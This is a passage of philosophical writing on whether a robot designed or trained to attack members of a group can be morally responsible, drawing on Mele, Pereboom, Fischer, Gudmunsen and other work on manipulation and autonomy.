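Mele has argued for decades that origins do matter. His most famous example comes from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, and Hakli and Mäkelä quote it in full. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented, but after many years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and destroy any that compete with them. Beth now loves working all day, and when she reflects critically on her life, she approves of it just as Ann approves of hers.

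Ann and Beth now have the same psychological structure in every relevant respect, so on a structural account either both are autonomous or neither is. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he's right, autonomy depends partly on the past.

Mele explains the difference by how the two women came to have their values. Ann developed hers "under her own steam", while the dean's brainwashers imposed Beth's on her. Both women are stuck with their values, which Mele calls unsheddable. He counts a value as unsheddable only if its holder has no way of shedding it, even indirectly. A man who can't simply decide to stop hating his brother can still shed his hatred if he is able to see a therapist who would help him stop.

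Mele calls values like Beth's compelled. He holds that nobody authentically possesses a compelled value unless they arranged the compulsion themselves, as Ann would have done if she had paid a hypnotist to make her love of philosophy permanent.

The brainwashers bypassed the control that Beth already had over her own mind, but the robot had no such control when its designer gave it the wish to fight. Mele considered a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent who already has certain unsheddable attitudes, identifies with them and has reasons for doing so. The devil doesn't bypass any capacity for control, because the agent had none before. Mele still thought it reasonable to call the attitudes compelled, and he extended the idea to agents who already exist but can't yet control their mental lives when someone engineers their attitudes. Version 3 fits this description.

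Some philosophers reach the opposite verdict about Beth. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, accepts that some kinds of brainwashing remove responsibility. The brainwashed soldiers in the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate* are not to blame, because their own values and judgement play no part in what they do. This excuse depends on the soldiers' state when they act, and it doesn't apply to Beth, whose new values inform her judgements in the usual way. If she deliberately injured Ann to hold back Ann's research, she would be showing how little Ann's safety mattered to her compared with her own success. Talbert thinks that asking Ann not to blame Beth would be like asking Ann to treat the injury as an accident or an attack by a wild animal.

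He also doubts that the exemption could wear off. Suppose ten years pass. It is hard to believe that Beth has done nothing since the brainwashing that deserves praise or blame. But the brainwashing still affects her conclusions whenever she reconsiders her values, so if she was not responsible on the first morning, it is unclear what would have made her responsible since.

The man in the square could say much the same about Version 3, which hurt him deliberately and thinks it was right to do so. A defender of the historical view would reply that the contempt is real but does not really belong to Version 3. That reply is less convincing for Version 3 than for Beth. Beth had different values before the dean interfered, and it is natural to think of those as her real ones. Version 3 never had other values, so if its wish to fight isn't really its own, the reason can't be that the wish replaced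 values that were.

### The argument from engineering

Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's theory to argue against robot responsibility in general. Most arguments for this conclusion claim that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or empathy, but engineers can always reply that future robots will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that robots have higher-order desires, consciousness and emotions, and that they can critically reflect on their values and adopt the ones they think reasons support best.

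1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent does not hold a want autonomously if the want is compelled, meaning that the agent cannot shed it and did not acquire it through its own control over its mind.
3. Every robot must have some built-in want, because a robot without one would do nothing at all.
4. The robot cannot shed its built-in want.
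5. Its engineers gave it the want, and it had no control over this.
6. If an action is rooted in a compelled want, this undermines the agent's responsibility for the action.

On this argument the robot is not responsible for the broken arm, however intelligent and reflective it may be.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning makes no difference. They accept that a robot can learn to behave in ways that surprise its designers. But it needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn anything, and that objective guides what it learns. Version 2 may have acquired a liking for narrow streets, where people can't easily get away from it, without anyone programming it. It acquired the liking because narrow streets led to more injuries, which raised its reward.

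The soldier's son who becomes a peace activist had as little say in the values his father gave him as the robot had in its wish to fight, but he was able to shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots can't shed the attitudes their engineers give them.

They compared robots with groups that can act as agents, such as a committee or a company, though they acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since a group can act only through its members and a robot can act when nobody is controlling it. A group's members set it up for some purpose of their own, and this purpose also gives the group the point of view from which it reflects on what it values. The comparison suggests a reason to distrust Version 3's reflection. When Version 3 asks itself whether fighting is worthwhile, it may be judging by other values that came from the same designer.

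In 2016, Hakli and Mäkelä concluded cautiously that having all the capacities of a moral agent "may not be enough", and described their aim as finding support for a common intuition. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they claim more firmly that robots cannot have the relevant kind of autonomy because they are products of engineering.

### Wants that nobody chose

People don't choose their first desires either. A newborn baby wants food and warmth and dislikes pain before it has any control over its mind. Most adults couldn't get rid of their dislike of pain if they tried, so it seems to be compelled in the same way as the attitudes of the devil's creature. This dislike also guides a good deal of learning, such as learning to avoid hot stoves and bullies. If people aren't responsible for any action rooted in a compelled want, they may not be responsible for very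 much.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect an objection like this. They answer that they don't object to the idea that outside causes determine people's characters, but that engineering is the wrong kind of cause. It's hard to see why on their view. They can't say the trouble with engineering is that somebody does it on purpose, because they accept Mele's claim that compulsion needn't come from an agent. (The zygote and four-case arguments concern whether a designer's purposes matter in their own right, and Gudmunsen thinks some special kinds of design could produce autonomous agents.) That leaves only the fact that the robot neither controlled how it got the want nor can get rid of it, which is equally true of people's desire to avoid pain.

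Cyr argues that acting freely can't require having had control over the character one acts from. If it did, people would have needed to exercise that control freely at some earlier time, which would have required control over their character at a time earlier still. Since our lives have a beginning, none of us could ever have acted freely. Cyr concludes that anyone's first free action must come from a character they had no control over, and that Beth and a programmed machine can therefore act freely too. But he thinks Beth has much less control over what she does than someone who hasn't been manipulated, just as a novice tennis player has some control over where her serve lands but much less than an expert.

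Hakli and Mäkelä could still distinguish the wish to fight from the dislike of pain. The dislike of pain is compatible with very different lives, and the soldier's son presumably had it both as a mercenary and as a peace activist. A wish to attack members of group A does much more to determine what a robot will do, particularly when one of them is crossing the square. So someone might say that a compelled want undermines responsibility for an action to the extent that it determines whether the agent will do it. This would leave responsibility for most human actions intact while still counting against holding Version 3 responsible. But the argument would no longer apply to robots in general. Suppose that a designer gave a robot only a strong curiosity about how to live, and that the robot came to favour fighting after years of reading and talking to people. Its built-in want would have determined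 very little, and its position would be closer to the son's.

### Wants that the robot could drop

Version 4 can give up its wish to fight, so the wish is not compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that some deeper want must be compelled, since every robot needs a want to start with. But the robot need not keep that want forever. A girl may take up the piano only to please her mother, and still be playing years after she has stopped caring what her mother thinks, because she now has other reasons to play. A robot might likewise replace its built-in wants one at a time, using the wants it still has to assess each one. Hakli and Mäkelä say only that a robot's built-in attitudes "seem" unsheddable, without arguing that they must be.

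They also treat a robot's reward function as one of its wants. But what a robot learns to want can differ from what its reward measures, as the red armbands showed, so a reward the robot can't alter isn't the same as a want it can't lose. Their argument still has some force, because if Version 2 lost interest in hurting people while the same reward stayed in place, the reward might well train that interest back into it.

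Suppose, though, that Version 4 does have a deeper want it can't shed, such as a wish to keep group B safe, and that it keeps its wish to fight because it thinks fighting serves this end. Then its decision to keep the wish depends on something it didn't choose. Talbert makes a similar point about Beth. Even if she later became able to shed her new values, the brainwashing could still affect whether she decided to. He takes this as a problem for historical accounts, which would then imply that being able to shed her values makes no difference.

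In Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", which Cyr discusses, a character called Mark has an extreme form of Version 4's ability. Brain damage leaves him unable to enjoy anything until a doctor gives him an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he finds everybody beautiful and loves every piece of music. Then he gets software that lets him adjust his likes and dislikes. He chooses to crave fruit instead of junk food and sets himself up to fall in love with a woman called Julia. He worries that the choice is not truly his, because he could only make it using desires that came from the dead men. Eventually he decides his situation is much like everybody else's, since evolution and his parents had already given him desires he didn't choose.

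If Mark chose Julia, then Version 4 can equally make its own choice to keep or drop its wish to fight. Mele's theory, on which Hakli and Mäkelä rely, seems to allow this. In the same 1995 book, Mele imagined Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and a robust ability to shed any of them. He argued that, other things being equal, she can possess her values autonomously from the start. Version 4 is in the same position with its wish to fight, even though a designer rather than magic put the wish there.

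### Wants that the robot could not drop

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is most persuasive for Version 3, which can't shed its wish to fight. But the argument still depends on the claim that nobody holds a compelled want autonomously, and some human cases make this doubtful. Some mothers love their babies within an hour of giving birth and could not stop if they tried. They didn't cultivate the love, and hormones may have played a large part in causing it. Few people would infer that the love isn't really theirs. Perhaps it is theirs because it fits with things they already cared about, but that explanation is structural, and Version 3's wish to fight also fits with what it cares about.

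Mele could answer that these mothers developed their other values over many years and that the love grew out of those values, whereas Version 3 did nothing comparable. To see how much this matters, we can imagine a robot that starts with only a mild, easily shed interest in fighting. It decides to become fiercer, practises until it has no qualms left, and ends up with the same unsheddable wish as Version 3. Mele describes a similar man, a killer called Chuck, who enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty, so he deliberately trained himself out of the guilt. Mele thinks that Chuck is responsible for his murders. But if manipulators implant Chuck's values in a kind woman overnight and she then kills her neighbour, Mele thinks that she is not responsible, even if she wholeheartedly approves of the killing.

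Talbert objects that anyone who set out to become a killer would presumably already have found the life attractive, and that Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If Chuck has to be responsible for his adult values, he should also have to be responsible for the boyhood values that led to them, and Talbert sees no principled place to stop. This is a good objection to anyone who requires people to have made themselves what they are. It is less damaging to Mele, who can accept that Chuck had only some control over how he turned out. The self-trained robot would also have had some control, while Version 3 had none.

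A robot that does not hold a want autonomously may still be responsible for acting on it. If Version 3 could have held back in the square, the compelled wish may explain why it felt drawn to hit the man without excusing it for hitting him.

Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability offers a compromise in which the attack is attributable to Version 3 but Version 3 is not accountable for it. Talbert would reject this because he thinks malicious treatment is enough by itself to make blame appropriate.

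### Agents with no past

Historical accounts of responsibility come in two kinds, and the robot may be responsible under one but not the other. Under a positive requirement, an agent must have the right sort of past to be responsible, so nobody can be responsible for the first thing they ever do. A negative requirement rules out only agents with the wrong sort of past. In his 2025 paper, Mele defends only a negative requirement.

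Under Mele's requirement, an agent is not responsible for an action if four conditions are met. First, for years the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do that sort of thing. Second, the agent was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulators suddenly transformed the values without the agent's consent, making the action attractive. Fourth, the transformation either left the agent unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or left an ability to do otherwise that depended entirely on the implanted values.

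Version 3 meets none of the first three conditions, because it had no earlier values to transform. But suppose a robot had guarded a hospital for ten years, had come to care about its patients through its own efforts, and was responsible for being gentle. One night an engineer rewrites its values, and the next morning it attacks a man from group A because it can no longer bring itself to do anything else. This robot would be excused under Mele's requirement, but one built to want to fight would not be. The difference is that the hospital robot had a character of its own for the engineer to destroy, although the other robot had even less chance to be good.

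This does not make Version 3 guilty, because Mele's requirement describes one way of escaping responsibility, and there may be others. He gives an example in which manipulators turn a badly behaved little boy called Mike into a kind one overnight. Mike is too young to have been responsible for his old values, so the four conditions don't apply. Mele is still strongly inclined to deny that Mike deserves credit for his kindness the next day, because it came entirely from implanted values that were very different from his own. But this reasoning also depends on Mike having had other values before.

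Mele imagines agents with no past, which he calls "minutelings". They are cloned human bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years while machines exercise their muscles. The scientists then give each body a copy of some real person's mind, complete with false memories, and it lives for at most a minute. Suppose that a minuteling and the person whose mind was copied face the same moral decision. The person is responsible for what he decides, but Mele is agnostic about the minuteling. If a factory copied Version 4's mind into a new body, the copy would raise the same puzzle on the day it was switched on.

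John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsible agents must have come to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets for attitudes such as resentment, and that they must base this view on evidence in an appropriate way. If the evidence has to come from the results of past actions, a robot could not be responsible for its first actions. It might be responsible for later ones, after it had hurt someone, seen how people reacted and understood why.

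Mele doubts that the source of this self-image matters so much. He describes Phil, a kind man who has convinced himself through philosophical argument that it is never fair to praise or blame anyone. Surgeons implant the opposite belief while he sleeps. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him that belief. The same reasoning suggests that if a designer gave Version 4 an accurate view of itself as an agent that others could resent, it would not have to develop that view through experience.

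Mele rejects the idea that responsibility for an action always requires responsibility for some part of the state of mind behind it, because a child could then never perform a first responsible action. He suggests that a weaker principle may be true, on which an agent with no responsibility at all for its state of mind lacks full-blown responsibility for what it does. That would fit small children, whose first responsible actions are probably things like helping a playmate find his shoes. He suspects that stories about newly created adults are hard to judge because they combine a beginner's lack of history with extreme adult behaviour, such as a gruesome murder. The same difficulty arises if Version 4 breaks the man's arm an hour after somebody first switches it on. If the weaker principle is right, the robot could bear some responsibility for the attack, but less than if it had kept the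 wish to fight through years of opportunities to give it up.

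## Whether it matters that a designer, not nature, shaped the robot

The usual objection to excusing robots because somebody designed them is that the same reasoning seems to excuse humans too, since genes and upbringing shaped us. Gudmunsen quotes a version by Behdadi and Munthe, who think that a rule excluding machines for this reason would "fail to distinguish between human and artificial entities".

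The objection works only if design and nature are alike in every way that affects responsibility. They differ in at least one way, since a designer had a purpose in giving the robot its wish to fight, while nobody planned the bad temper that a man inherits from his grandfather. Philosophers have invented many stories about people whose wrongdoing somebody else planned. Most wanted to know whether compatibilism is true, but a robot fits easily into their stories.

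### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is about Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In all four cases, determinism is true and Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility: he can respond to reasons, he approves of the desire he acts on, and the desire is not irresistible. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the cases roughly as follows.

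- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. They press a button just before he starts thinking about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
- Case 2: The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason in the same egoistic way, intending him to kill White.
- Case 3: There are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
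- Case 4: Plum grows up in an ordinary deterministic world where nobody manipulates him, and ends up with the same tendencies anyway.

Pereboom then argues:

1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4.
4. In Case 4, Plum is like any ordinary person in a deterministic world.
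5. So if determinism is true, ordinary people are not responsible for what they do.

The step from Case 1 to Case 2 matters most for the robot. Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to hold Plum responsible in Case 2 just because more time has passed since the neuroscientists intervened. It seems irrelevant whether they did so a few seconds or forty years before the killing.

To put the robot in Plum's place, we need one that meets the same conditions. Version 1 won't do, because its crude machinery would be enough to explain why it isn't responsible. A robot that reflects, like Version 3 or Version 4, could be a fair substitute if it can also respond to reasons. The argument would then go like this:

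1. An operator presses a button as the man from group A comes into view. This makes the robot give so much weight to hurting group A that it decides to break his arm. The robot is not responsible.
2. It makes no difference if a designer produced the same reasoning at the factory instead.
3. It makes no difference if the robot left the factory with no opinion about group A and learned to hate them from its neighbours.
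4. It makes no difference if the neighbours were perfectly pleasant and the robot came to hate group A through a series of ordinary experiences, each of which determined what happened next.
5. So the robot is not responsible in this last case either.

The robot in the square belongs at the second step, and a man who came to hate group A through ordinary experience belongs at the last. The two are in much the same position, so the argument doesn't set the robot apart from a human attacker.

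### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses only one story. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and exact present state. She assembles a zygote atom by atom in a woman called Mary, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose act will bring the event about. Ernie will be very self-controlled. When the day comes, he will think rationally about what to do, decide that the act is best, and do it.

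1. Ernie is not responsible for the act.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody is responsible for anything.

Diana never interferes with Ernie's mind, because she has finished her work before he has one. That makes him more like a robot than the Plum of Case 1 is. The robot version of the argument is easy to write:

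1. A designer who knows the laws and the exact state of the world builds a robot because she has worked out that it will break this man's arm on this afternoon. The robot is not responsible.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, the robot's origin does not differ significantly from the origin of any person in a deterministic world.
3. So people in a deterministic world are not responsible either.

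No real designer knows as much as Diana. The designer of the fighting robot meant it to attack members of group A but had never heard of the man in the square. Gudmunsen points out that Pereboom's neuroscientists are more like human designers than Diana is, since they are fallible and know only some of Plum's future dispositions.

How much the designer planned also matters. Patrick Todd suggests that Diana's planning counts only against Ernie's responsibility for the act she was aiming at, so he might still be responsible for being rude to his sister. In Mele's second version of the story, Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do, which leaves nothing for him to be responsible for. The fighting robot falls between these two cases because its designer planned for attacks on group A but did not plan where it would wait for people or how it would approach them.

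### If nobody deserves blame

Pereboom accepts the conclusion of his argument and also rejects the main libertarian theories, so he is a sceptic about moral responsibility. The *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* calls his position "optimistic skepticism" because he thinks people could live well without believing in this kind of desert.

The drawback of the sceptical argument is that it makes the robot, its designer and a man who breaks somebody's arm out of spite equally undeserving of blame. A sceptic can still say that we should stop dangerous machines and dangerous people, but can't use the argument to excuse the robot and still blame the designer.

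Determinism may not be what excuses Plum, either. De Marco and Cyr describe "parallel cases", which involve manipulation without determinism. In one, manipulators change the values of Paru, a gentle woman, while she is asleep. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious. She kills one of the twins. Many people would still excuse her, although her decision was not determined. If they are right, manipulation is a problem for some libertarians too.

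De Marco and Cyr know of only one parallel case in which the manipulator designs the agent from the start, as Diana does. They say it is hard to write such a case so that the agent meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems not responsible. So a libertarian could hold that a designed robot would be responsible if its decisions were undetermined in the right way, though mere randomness would not be enough.

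### Saying that the manipulated agent is responsible

Compatibilists have to reject a premise. They can say that the manipulated agent is responsible, which Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply. Or they can give a soft-line reply, which accepts that the agent is not responsible but claims that he differs from ordinary people in some way that matters.

Frankfurt's structural account commits him to the hard line in almost every case. Watson takes it too. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Watson says he can't see any difference between "natural and purposeful forms of determination" that would affect freedom. On this view, if Version 3 isn't responsible for the broken arm, that is because its mind lacks something, not because of the designer's purpose.

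The hard line is most difficult to accept in Case 1, where a hard-liner has to say that Plum may be to blame for a murder he would not have committed if somebody in a laboratory hadn't pressed a button. McKenna tries to make this easier to accept by going through Pereboom's cases backwards. He says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, and so should be agnostic. If no neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, as Pereboom insists, this person should be agnostic about Case 1 as well.

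McKenna's reversal shows only that somebody who is undecided about whether ordinary people are responsible shouldn't use Pereboom's argument to decide whether the robot is. Showing that the robot is responsible would take a separate argument. McKenna supports his view with real people who change suddenly without having planned it, such as some new parents and religious converts. We usually go on holding these people responsible for what they do. But nobody arranged their changes for a purpose, so a critic can reply that they differ from the case of the button in the way that matters.

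There are milder versions of the hard line. McKenna has suggested that someone whose values were suddenly replaced may be fully responsible for what he does next but responsible for fewer things overall, because he isn't responsible for the character he is acting from. Montminy and Tinney think that Plum is less blameworthy in Case 1 than an ordinary murderer, since it is harder for him to do the right thing. It is harder in the sense that, across many slightly different situations in which he could profit by killing someone, he holds back in only a few. If the robot would have hit the man in almost any version of that afternoon, it would still be blameworthy on this view, but less so.

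John Martin Fischer takes a soft line on Case 1 and a hard line on Case 2 and on Ernie. In Case 1, he says, the reasoning that leads to the murder isn't Plum's own, because the neuroscientists have overridden the way he reasons. In Case 2 they gave him the only way of reasoning he has ever had, so it doesn't follow that it isn't his. Pereboom's remark about a few seconds and forty years doesn't really answer this, because Fischer's distinction rests on the fact that in Case 1 there was already somebody to override, not on the length of time.

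On this view, as on Mele's, the hospital robot that an engineer rewrote overnight has an excuse that a robot built to want to fight does not have.

### Finding a difference between manipulated and ordinary agents

A soft-line reply has to say how being designed differs from being shaped by nature. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, notes that anyone who gives this reply is committed to saying that the agent in some of the cases fails to meet a plausible compatibilist condition on responsibility. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, thinks that a directly manipulated agent isn't exercising intentional agency at all, because the process that produces the movement includes somebody else's activity. This is plausible when an operator controls the robot with a button, but harder to apply when the designer finished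 work on it years before it acts.

That is a general problem for soft-line replies. Whenever a compatibilist adds a condition, an opponent can try to describe a new case in which the manipulated agent meets it. If the condition is that nobody bypassed the agent's capacities, the opponent can cite Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana made him.

Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, argues that manipulation stories threaten compatibilism more seriously as counterexamples than through any resemblance between manipulated agents and ordinary ones, which compatibilists have worried about too much. If Plum meets every condition on the compatibilist's list and still isn't responsible, the list is incomplete, whether or not ordinary people are responsible. The same would be true of a list of requirements for a robot to be responsible.

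### Wolf's android

Susan Wolf imagines an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human being, but a programmer has fixed all its actions, choices and thoughts. The programmer stays connected to it and may program its responses from moment to moment. Wolf concludes that it would be a mistake to resent the android or feel grateful to it. It may seem to consider reasons before it acts, but it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

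*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page that quotes Wolf at length, objects that an android under its programmer's continuous control is really a remote-controlled vehicle. To make it act like a person, the programmer would always need to know what it was seeing and hearing, like someone steering a submarine from a ship. Resenting the android would then be a sensible way of resenting its operator. But if the programmer stored a program in the android and walked away, and it still behaved just like a person, whatever makes us think that people are responsible would be equally true of the android.

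The same page also has an argument on the other side. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys to shoot anyone who opens his door. Later he builds a robot that scans people's faces and shoots anyone who isn't on its list of friends. It adds people to the list when it sees Ted chatting to them at the door. One day the postman is ill, and the robot kills his replacement. Nobody would think of punishing the robot or the strings. The argument is that both have only derived agency, which comes from Ted, and that anything designed and programmed also has only derived agency. On this view, learning doesn't change that, because the agency then derives from whoever hands out the rewards. Even artificial evolution doesn't change it if somebody directs the process.

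Ted's robot is a poor test of this claim because it is hardly more flexible than Version 1. If an identical machine had come together by chance in a scrapyard, we still wouldn't blame it for shooting the postman. So our reluctance to blame Ted's robot doesn't show that being designed excuses it. To test that, we would need a machine as thoughtful as Version 4, and it is much less obvious whether we should blame such a machine.

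### The causal-source test

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias propose a more precise account of what is wrong with manipulation. They think an agent is responsible for an action only if the action's causal source is in the agent. Gudmunsen gives four steps for finding that source.

1. List the things that helped to cause the action, including the agent's own decision-making and anybody else's plans.
2. For each one, ask how closely the action depends on it. Would the action have happened without it? Would it still have led to the action if other circumstances had been different?
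3. Compare the answers. The causal source is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action.
4. See whether the source lies in the agent's own reasoning or somewhere beyond the agent's control.

Suppose you decide to go home. If you had decided to stay out, you would have stayed out, and your decision would have got you home in all sorts of circumstances. A flat tyre might have stopped you, but your going home depends much more closely on your decision than on your tyres. So you are the source of your going home. You would not be the source if a determined kidnapper had been ready to take you home whatever you decided.

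Ernie fails the test. If Diana had wanted a different event, she would have assembled a different zygote. If the circumstances had been different, she would have adjusted for them and still brought about the event she wanted. Ordinary parents don't have this control, because their child's actions thirty years later don't vary reliably with their decision to conceive.

If a designer fixed the robot's target, the source of its attack could be either the robot's reasoning or the designer's plan. The man would have been safe if the robot's reasoning had come out differently, but that was very unlikely while the plan stayed the same. If the designer had wanted the robot to attack group B, it would have done so. If an early model had decided not to fight, the designer would have adjusted the next one until it fought. The plan is more strongly connected to the attack than the robot's reasoning is,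 so the robot is not responsible.

But the answer depends on how we describe the action. The designer's plan reliably leads to attacks on members of group A, but not to an attack on this man at this time, which depends on where the robot chose to wait and whom it noticed. So the designer might be the causal source of the robot's attacking people, while the robot is the source of its attacking this man and not the woman behind him. This difficulty is greatest for Version 2. Its designer decided what it would be rewarded for, but it creeps up on people because of what it learned.

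The conclusion is different for a robot whose aims arose in open-ended learning, such as the curious robot that came to favour fighting only after years of reading and talking to people. Those years would have produced the same wish to fight even if its designer had hoped for a peaceful robot. Because the attack doesn't depend closely on what the designer wanted, the robot's own reasoning can be the causal source of the attack.

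Artificial evolution could have the same effect. Suppose thousands of generations of robots competed for charging points and built copies of themselves with small random changes. If group A happened to guard most of the charging points, robots that liked attacking group A might leave more copies than the rest, although nobody planned this. But if an engineer had set up the competition so that only robots that attacked group A could win, the engineer's plan would still be the best predictor of the result. Gudmunsen thinks this is true of today's machine learning, probably including methods that engineers call evolutionary.

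### Must the cause be another person?

Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that an outside cause doesn't always excuse the agent. If a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might have the stronger connection to the crash, but the driver is still to blame for not paying attention.

Gudmunsen responds by changing the test so that an agent escapes responsibility only if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. Potholes and genes don't count. People had no say in their evolved desire for sugar and salt, but evolution isn't an agent, so this desire doesn't threaten their autonomy. He thinks evolved desires even give people some protection, because anyone who wants to control a person has to overcome those desires. Most robots have no such protection, because everything in them came from a designer.

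Robyn Repko Waller thinks another agent's influence reduces blame only if that agent also intended the action. Gudmunsen disagrees. Suppose the designer wanted only to protect group B, but knew the robot would attack group A as an unwanted side effect. On Waller's view, the designer's influence would be no reason to blame the robot less. Gudmunsen would treat the robot as if its designer had wanted the attacks.

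Gudmunsen's version gives a clear answer to the objection about genes and upbringing, but it is harder to accept in other cases. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman whose values change overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm above her house. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses a woman whose values psychologists rewrote will probably want to excuse Natalie too. Gudmunsen considers a similar case and accepts that the victim of the storm is still autonomous, comparing her to somebody who has the bad luck to be born in Nazi Germany.

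It is hard to accept that a designer's involvement changes whether the robot is responsible. If lightning struck a gentle robot and left it wanting to attack group A, the robot would have had no more say than if an engineer had done it. Fischer makes the same point about Ernie. Diana could have made exactly the same zygote by accident, so it is unclear why her role should make any difference to Ernie's responsibility. Whether an engineer or a storm changed the robot does matter when we ask who else is to blame, and that may be why it also seems to matter to the robot's own responsibility.

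### Whether anyone could design a responsible robot

In his thesis, Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but doesn't have to. He rejects some shortcuts to building an autonomous robot. A designer could write a list of desires and have the robot's desires drawn from it at random, but the designer would still have written the list. Desires generated completely at random would probably not produce a coherent agent. A designer could also set out to build a free robot, but would then have to choose its brain, its senses and everything else about it, and its actions would trace back to those choices. He thinks the most promising method is to let robots evolve under conditions that don't determine what they will come to want.

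He has since argued that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make them much harder to build than others. For Frankfurt, the designer needs to give the robot the right kind of mind, but can do so in any way. For Fischer, the robot's way of reasoning must also be its own, so nobody should override it later. On Gudmunsen's version of the causal-source test, the designer has to give up control over what the robot will do. The fighting robot could meet the first two requirements, but it would fail the third because its designer decided whom it would attack.

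Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, is less hopeful. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling how they choose. Someone with no real alternative, like Jones in Frankfurt's example, can still be responsible if he does what he wants. But if a manipulator secretly alters his mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything else, he is no longer choosing freely. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is a form of covert manipulation that never stops, because the design supplies the beliefs and desires that the machine chooses with.

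He doesn't think a machine could escape its original design by rewriting its own code, because it would use the values in that design to decide what to rewrite. Companies are also designed for a purpose, but he thinks they can be responsible because, unlike machines, they are made up of people, whose wills the company's design doesn't control.

Yet he allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its designer's influence were weak enough. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from happy people. He suggests there may be a threshold below which a designer's influence no longer excuses the machine, but doesn't say where it would be.

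His argument about self-revision would also count against human responsibility, since people start with values they didn't choose. Once Courtenage accepts that weak designs are different, his disagreement with Gudmunsen is mostly about how much freedom a designer must leave the robot to change its values. Neither of them would hold the robot responsible if its designer had firmly fixed its wish to attack group A. Version 4 is more difficult because its designer gave it both the wish and the ability to drop it. If it would have kept or dropped the wish for reasons the designer couldn't foresee, the designer's influence may have been too weak to rule out responsibility.

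### How far to trust the intuitions

All these arguments begin with our reaction to a story, and we may be reacting to the wrong thing. Fischer suggests that when people excuse manipulated agents, they are responding to the agents' lack of autonomy, but he thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Other philosophers suspect that people are so angry with the manipulator that they forget to blame the person who acted. De Marco and Cyr describe two ways to check this: we can suppose that Diana is insane, and so not to blame, or we can remove the manipulator, as in Natalie's case. If Ernie and Natalie still seem innocent, anger at somebody else can't be the explanation.

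Experiments suggest that several factors affect how much ordinary people blame someone who has been manipulated. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw found that people blame someone less for a bad act if a third party intended him to do it, but only if what he did closely matched what the third party had in mind. Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo found that manipulation reduces blame most when it bypasses the person's own mental states. Chandra Sripada's results suggest that people excuse a manipulated man because they think the manipulation has damaged his mind, not because he lacks ultimate control over what he does. That would help compatibilists, since most people in a deterministic world don't have this kind of damage.

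If people judged robots the same way, they would probably be more lenient towards a robot that attacked exactly the people its designer had chosen than towards one that picked a victim the designer had never considered. They might be less lenient towards Version 3 than towards a robot under an operator's control, because Version 3's own reflection plays a part in what it does. But these experiments were about human beings. People might excuse a robot only because it is a machine, even if they were told nothing about a designer. A fair experiment would compare two robots with identical minds, one whose designer wanted the attack and one whose wish to fight nobody had planned.

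Even then, the results would show what people treat as an excuse, not whether the excuse is a good one. McKenna points out that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary dealings with each other, and he expects them to be inconclusive in cases as strange as Plum's. A robot with a built-in enemy is at least as strange. The intuition that it can't be to blame deserves more weight if people still have it after we change the designer's motives, remove the designer and make the robot's mind more like ours. People probably would still have it about a robot under an operator's control, but it is much weaker for one that has spent ten years forming its own view of group A.

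## Whether the robot can recognise reasons not to attack

The man in the square was unarmed and threatening nobody, which was a good reason not to break his arm. If the robot could not have recognised that reason, blaming it for failing to act on the reason seems unfair, regardless of who made it want to fight. Many compatibilists think responsibility depends mainly on the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them.

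### Moderate reasons-responsiveness

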